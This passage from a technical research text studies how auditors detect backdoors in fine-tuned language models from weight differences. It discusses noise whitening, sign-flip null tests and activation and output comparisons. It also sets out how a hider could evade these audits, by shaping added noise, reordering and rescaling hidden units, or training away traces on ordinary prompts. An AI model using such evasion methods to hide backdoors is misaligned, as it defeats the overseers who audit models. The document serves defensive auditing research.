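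When Khilar extended the scan to layer 20, it recovered no triggers from the models whose signal lay beyond the original scan. In one of these models, scanning only layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked the trigger first, so the wider scan missed a signal that was present. This happened because layers differ greatly in how high a token can score by chance. In clean models, the highest z ranged from 0.9 to 14.7 depending on the layer and the type of matrix. The scan keeps each token's highest score from any layer, so a chance score from a layer where such scores run high can outrank a real signal from another layer.

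Khilar therefore tried dividing each layer's scores by the highest score a clean model reached in that layer. This improved results in none of the nine conditions tested and worsened them in six. On SmolLM2, recovery fell from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8 for ordinary backdoors, and from 2 of 2 to none for models trained at a different learning rate.

Khilar's explanation is that large changes to a layer during fine-tuning produce both high chance scores, which raise the ceiling, and the strongest trace of the trigger. For the MLP matrices, the ceiling averaged 9.3 in layers 0 to 8 but only 3.3 in layers 10 to 20. Dividing by the ceiling therefore reduces the scores most where the signal is strongest. By contrast, the optimal weights that Baharav and colleagues derive for joined matrices are larger for matrices with a stronger signal.

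The ceilings were also hard to measure. Two clean models gave values for the same layer that differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0, and an auditor with only a few clean fine-tunes can't average that variation away. Khilar also considers reporting the top token from each layer and matrix type, which would leave the auditor with ten words to check, but has not measured how often this would raise false alarms on clean models.

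## Noise with structure, and comparisons that do not read the weights

The detection thresholds so far assume isotropic noise. When the noise level varies between rows, columns or directions, the same tests can raise false alarms or miss an update they would otherwise catch. But an auditor who can estimate the pattern will often find the update easier to detect than under isotropic noise of the same norm.

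### How unequal variances move the noise edge

In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with a root-mean-square noise level of σ, half the rows might have noise whose standard deviation is three times that of the other half. The norm of the noise is then the same as in the isotropic case, but the noise edge rises from 128σ to about 148σ. More than a hundred singular values of pure noise lie between 128σ and 148σ. An auditor who measured σ correctly but applied the isotropic formula would mistake all of them for components of an update.

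A single noisier row can cause the same error. In a square matrix, one row with more than √2 times the noise of the others produces an outlying singular value. At twice the noise, the top singular value is 15% above the edge, the same value that an update of 1.73 times the detection threshold would produce. The auditor can recognise this case from the recovered output direction, because about two thirds of its squared length lies on that row.

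Landa and Kluger (2023), in *The Dyson Equalizer*, simulated both problems in matrices with 1,000 rows and 2,000 columns. The signal had ten strong components and ten weak ones. In the first simulation, five rows and five columns were much noisier than the rest. They produced ten false components that ranked below the strong components but above the weak ones, so no cut-off could keep all the real components and exclude the false ones. In the second, the noise level varied across the whole matrix, and the noise's singular values spread so widely that they covered the weak components completely.

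### Rescaling the noise to a common level

The standard remedy is whitening, which transforms the matrix to make its noise isotropic. Leeb and Romanov (2018), in *Optimal spectral shrinkage and PCA with heteroscedastic noise*, treat the columns as samples whose noise has covariance Σ and multiply each column by Σ^(−1/2). They prove that this improves the signal-to-noise ratio for generic signals, meaning signals whose directions have no special relation to the noise.

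The gain is easy to calculate when the noise level varies only between rows. If row i has noise level σᵢ and the auditor divides the row by σᵢ, the squared strength of a rank-one update becomes

$$s^2 \sum_i \frac{u_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

The auditor then compares its square root with 64, the usual threshold for noise of size 1 in this matrix. The next table shows this comparison for the example in which half of the rows have three times the noise of the others.

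| Noise and update | s needed without rescaling | s needed after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | 64σ | 64σ |
| Uneven noise, update spread over all rows | 85σ | 38σ |
| Uneven noise, update only in the quiet rows | 109σ | 29σ |
| Uneven noise, update only in the noisy rows | 72σ | 86σ |

Uneven noise hides a spread-out update better than isotropic noise does if the auditor doesn't rescale, but much less well if the auditor does. This holds for any pattern of row variances, because the average of 1/σᵢ² is never smaller than one divided by the average of σᵢ². The last row shows why Leeb and Romanov need generic signals. If the update sits where the noise is strongest, rescaling shrinks the update along with the noise, and the auditor does better without it.

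Whitening also requires the auditor to know Σ or estimate it accurately. The auditor has only one weight difference, Y, which may contain the update as well as noise. Estimating the full covariance from Y does not work, because multiplying Y by (YYᵀ)^(−1/2) makes all its singular values equal, so the update no longer stands out from the noise. The auditor could instead estimate Σ from matrices that contain only noise, but seldom knows which those are.

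A more modest approach estimates one noise level for each row and one for each column. Landa, Zhang and Kluger (2021), in *Biwhitening Reveals the Rank of a Count Matrix*, show that rescaling rows and columns until the noise variance averages 1 in each of them restores the Marchenko–Pastur law, even if the variances of individual entries still differ. The noise edge is then √m + √n again. They find the scaling factors by alternately rescaling the rows and the columns until the variances in each have the required sum.

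The method was designed for counts, such as how often each word appears in a document. For many kinds of count data, the variance is a quadratic function of the mean, so each entry's noise level can be estimated from the data. Weight differences have no such relationship. An auditor could instead use the squared entries as variance estimates, since nearly all of each entry is noise. Averaging the squares over a row of 4,096 entries gives the row's variance to within about 2%. This works as long as the update is weak everywhere. If a strong update is concentrated in a few rows, those rows look noisy, and the rescaling suppresses the evidence.

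Landa and Kluger's later method avoids much of this problem. It estimates the noise in each row from all the singular vectors of Y, giving a component with singular value y the weight

$$\frac{\eta}{y^2 + \eta^2},$$

where η is the median singular value. A component ten times as strong as the median therefore gets only 2% of the median component's weight. In both simulations, the ten false components disappeared or the ten weak ones came back into view. The method still assumes that the noise entries are independent and that row and column factors capture how their variances differ.

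### Null models built from the weight difference itself

Instead of correcting the noise, an auditor can scramble Y many times and see how large the top singular value gets. The idea comes from parallel analysis. Horn, who invented that method, simulated data with the same variances as the original but no correlations, and kept a component only if it exceeded its simulated counterpart (Dobriban and Owen, 2017, *Deterministic parallel analysis*). A common version now permutes the entries within each column. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves that this version reliably selects the large components in certain large factor models, though it misses smaller ones. Like the shuffling that Prakash and Martin used, permuting breaks up aligned signals and is supposed to leave the noise statistically unchanged.

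Permuting does change the noise when variances differ within a column. Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, prove that it replaces all the variances in the column with their average. In one of their examples, the permutation test selected eleven components when there was only one. Permuting the matrix with quiet and noisy rows would similarly lower its noise edge from 148σ to 128σ, and the auditor would again report more than a hundred false components.

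Hong and colleagues flip the sign of each entry at random instead. Every entry keeps its size and position, so the pattern of variances stays the same. The random signs destroy the alignment of an aligned update, leaving it negligible beside the noise. If the auditor makes 19 flipped copies and raises an alarm only when Y's top singular value exceeds all of theirs, the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for matrices of any size and doesn't require an estimate of σ.

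The sign-flipping method depends on noise entries that are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Hong and colleagues show that symmetry matters less in large matrices, but independence is essential. When they made the noise dependent within blocks of entries, flipping the sign of each entry separately led them to select too many components. Flipping each block as a whole fixed this, but only because they knew where the blocks were.

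The update must also be spread out for the test to detect it. If it changes a single row, flipping signs leaves the length of that row unchanged, so the flipped copies have nearly the same outlier and the test does not flag the update. A strong component that survives flipping in this way can also raise the detection threshold for weaker ones. A strong, legitimate change to a few rows might therefore keep an auditor from detecting a weaker targeted update elsewhere in the matrix.

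The number of components selected depended heavily on the null model in Hong and colleagues' astronomical example, a matrix of 5,000 quasar spectra measured at 1,081 wavelengths. Column permutations selected 133 components or one, depending on how the test compared singular values. Sign flips selected four or two, and rescaling rows and columns selected seven. The true number is unknown, but the plot of singular values makes 133 implausible.

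Sign flips correct the false alarms but don't make the test more sensitive. In the example with uneven rows, they would place the edge correctly at 148σ, but a spread-out update would still need a strength of 85σ, compared with 38σ after rescaling. An auditor could rescale first and then use sign flips to set the alarm threshold.

### What shaping the noise costs the hider

A model doesn't use all input directions equally. In the TinyLlama matrix that Jokar examined, one direction accounted for a quarter of the squared length of the inputs, so noise that avoided it would have a quarter less squared effect on the output but keep almost all of its norm. More generally, noise that avoids the directions a model uses heavily should do less damage than isotropic noise, so the noise budgets estimated from rounding may be too low.

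However, the auditor can predict the pattern of such noise, because the directions that a model uses heavily depend mostly on the base model, which the auditor can run on ordinary text. Suppose the noise in a square matrix with 4,096 rows is ten times weaker along the 256 most heavily used input directions. If the auditor restricts Y to those directions, the detection threshold falls from 64σ to 3.2σ. An update whose input direction v is unrelated to them would have about a quarter of its strength there, so it would become detectable at roughly 13σ.

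Sparing the important directions from noise therefore exposes any update that reads from them. A test restricted to those directions would miss an update that reads only from the remaining ones, but ordinary activations are small there, so a trigger would have to produce an unusual activation to have much effect. Experiments would be needed to determine whether training can install a reliable backdoor that reads only from the remaining directions.

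Noise that varies by direction instead of by row also has dependent entries. Rescaling rows and columns cannot equalise it, and the sign-flip test would probably reject it even if it contained no update. The rejection would be correct, because the difference isn't independent noise, but the auditor would still have to explain the structure.

A disguise that resembles an ordinary fine-tune would avoid this suspicion. But it would have a few strong, aligned components, which can't cover a faint direction as isotropic noise does. If the disguise has 16 components and the targeted update has one, the auditor would typically find 17. The disguise would still make it harder to tell which one matters, much as a large legitimate fine-tune would. Khilar's standardisation against clean fine-tunes partly addresses this by discounting whatever such fine-tunes usually amplify.

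Aligned components can also damage the model more than isotropic noise of the same norm if they act on input directions the model often uses. Training can keep these effects harmless or even useful, but the disguise is then a second fine-tune.

### Innocent sources of noise

Whether an auditor should treat noise as suspicious depends on how often honest publishers produce it. Rounding is the most common source. Converting to bfloat16 adds little error, but a 4-bit release can have an error of about 10% of the norm of W, enough to hide a single component with about 0.15% of that norm.

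Unlike noise from a secret random draw, rounding error is often reproducible, so an auditor who knows the format can round the base model to the same permitted values before subtracting it from the fine-tuned model. Suppose an update changes each weight by a hundredth of a rounding step. About one weight in a hundred then moves to the next permitted value, and the rest show no difference. On average over many weights, the difference still equals the update, and the remaining noise is about a third as large as the original rounding error. This fails if the rounding method derives its permitted values from the fine-tuned weights or uses random numbers that the publisher didn't release.

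Differentially private training produces noise that is closer to isotropic. It limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example, usually by capping the length of each example's gradient and adding Gaussian noise at every step. With plain gradient descent, the accumulated noise is isotropic and grows with the square root of the number of steps. Optimizers that adapt the step size to each weight make the noise uneven. A publisher who used this method can state the noise level, learning rate and number of steps, and an auditor can check whether they fit the measured σ. The cap also limits the influence of poisoned examples, so a real privacy guarantee is some evidence against a backdoor that depends on only a few such examples.

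Merging combines the updates of several fine-tunes of the same base model. Averaging four updates reduces each one's components to a quarter of their strength and mixes them with those of the other three. Some methods also drop a random share of each update's entries and enlarge the rest to compensate. Dropping 90% of them this way adds noise about three times as large as a typical entry. That would ruin a comparison of individual weights, but a rank-one update spread evenly over a matrix with 4,096 rows would still be about 21 times the detection threshold.

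Fine-tuning on the same data with different random seeds also produces different weight changes, as in Lelle's larger model. An auditor therefore needs several clean fine-tunes to learn what is normal.

None of these sources would easily explain isotropic noise at 5% of the base norm in a 16-bit release, unless the publisher claims to have used private training. That would be an innocent explanation, and the auditor would have to verify the claim or examine the model in another way.

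### A large weight difference in an unchanged model

Structured changes to the weights don't have to change what the model computes. The hidden units of an MLP block have no natural order, so someone can reorder them, make the matching change in the block's input and output matrices, and leave its function the same. Subtracting the base weights then compares each unit with an unrelated one, and the difference can have a norm about 1.4 times that of W. Random noise that large would far exceed any noise budget, but the budget limits only changes that alter what the model computes, so it doesn't limit reordering.

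Petrowitsch and colleagues tested how this affects an audit, using a common score for methods that compare weights, activations and outputs: how high each method ranks a word that names the hidden behaviour. For methods that give a separate list for each layer, a word k with rank r in layer ℓ receives the combined score

$$\rho(k) = \sum_\ell \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(k)},$$

which favours words that rank fairly high in many layers. They tested five kinds of backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best weight method put a target word among the first ten of 72,558 in 11 of 12 settings. It reads each direction through a matrix that estimates what the direction will become by the time it reaches the model's output.

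The next table gives the best rank of any whale word for a backdoor that makes the model mention whales. One variant had its hidden units reordered and rescaled. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another not to give whale words noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Reordered and rescaled | Trained to leave no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
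| Weights, best method | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| Activations, best method | 2 | 2 | 368 |
| Outputs | 1 | 1 | 8,582 |

Reordering and rescaling did not affect the activation and output comparisons, because those comparisons depend only on what the model computes. The training that removed traces on ordinary prompts defeated both comparisons but left the weight method at rank 1. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that an auditor should use both kinds of method. These results come from single training runs on one model, and the score requires a target word that a real auditor wouldn't have. Someone reading the list from the top might therefore miss an entry at rank 101.

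The auditor can counter this fairly well by matching the units to those of the base model before subtracting. Fine-tuning changes each unit's weights only slightly, so its input weights should still point in almost the same direction as those of its counterpart in the base model. Even with 5% noise, the cosine between them would be about 0.999. If unrelated units resembled random vectors with 4,096 entries, the best chance match among 14,336 of them would have a cosine of only about 0.07. Real units are less random than that, but the gap between 0.07 and 0.999 leaves a lot of room for error.

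Rescaling a unit by a positive factor doesn't change these cosines, and the auditor can work out the factor from the lengths. All the factors in the experiment were powers of two, which cause no rounding error in ordinary number formats, so a correct match would have restored the original weight difference exactly, along with the first rank. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't try this.

Attention layers allow a wider range of harmless changes, because any invertible transformation of a head's value matrix, not just a reordering, can be undone in its output matrix. The auditor can compare the product of the two matrices, which such a transformation leaves unchanged. If both matrices have added noise, the product contains noise from each, so this comparison is somewhat noisier than subtracting one matrix from another.

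### What weight noise does to activations and outputs

Reordering is unusual because it leaves the model's function unchanged. Added noise changes the function, so it also affects methods that never read the weights. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the activation comparison that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested. It runs both models on text unrelated to the fine-tune, averages the activations at each of the first few positions, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference shows how fine-tuning shifted the model's internal state even on unrelated text. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 10,000 texts and the first five positions.

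For a single matrix that receives the same inputs in both models, let x̄ be the average input. The average difference in the output is

$$\mathbb E[(W+D+N)x] - \mathbb E[Wx] = D\bar x + N\bar x.$$

The noise doesn't average out over 10,000 texts, because N is the same matrix for every text. More text gives a better estimate of x̄ but doesn't shrink the term Nx̄.

Whether the update stands out depends on how strongly ordinary text activates it. For a rank-one update, the output ratio along u is s cos(v, x̄)/σ, as before, and the highest chance score among 72,558 words is typically about 4.7 standard deviations. If one word's direction matched u perfectly, it would therefore reach the top of the list at about

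$$s\,\cos(v,\bar x) = 4.7\,\sigma.$$

A fine-tune that shifts the model on nearly all text might have a cosine of 0.8, and the activation comparison would then need only 6σ to detect it, while an auditor who decomposes Y needs 64σ. The activation comparison needs 47σ if the cosine is 0.1, and about 300σ if it is 1/64, which is typical of unrelated directions. It therefore takes less noise to hide a backdoor that barely affects ordinary text from the activation comparison than from a singular value decomposition. A change that affects everything the model reads takes less noise to hide from the decomposition.

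These figures leave out the rest of the network. Activations in a middle layer contain noise from all the matrices before it, which makes the comparison harder, but later layers may respond more strongly to u than to a random direction, which would make it easier. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not add noise to any of their models, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

Output comparison has a similar weakness. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a version called Diff Mining, which takes the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, finds the 100 tokens at each position that the suspect model favours most compared with the base, and counts how often each token appears. Weight noise also changes these preferences. The part of each activation that differs between texts produces scattered changes that mostly disappear in the count, but the part shared by all texts produces the same changes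 every time, so some arbitrary tokens would appear often and could outrank the words that name the behaviour.

An auditor can at least measure the size of this effect by adding matching noise to several copies of the base model and running the same comparison on each, as with Khilar's clean models. If a word scores much higher for the suspect than for any of the noisy copies, noise alone is unlikely to be the cause. The auditor can't use the copies to remove the suspect's own noise, because each copy has a different N, so a trace weaker than that noise stays hidden.
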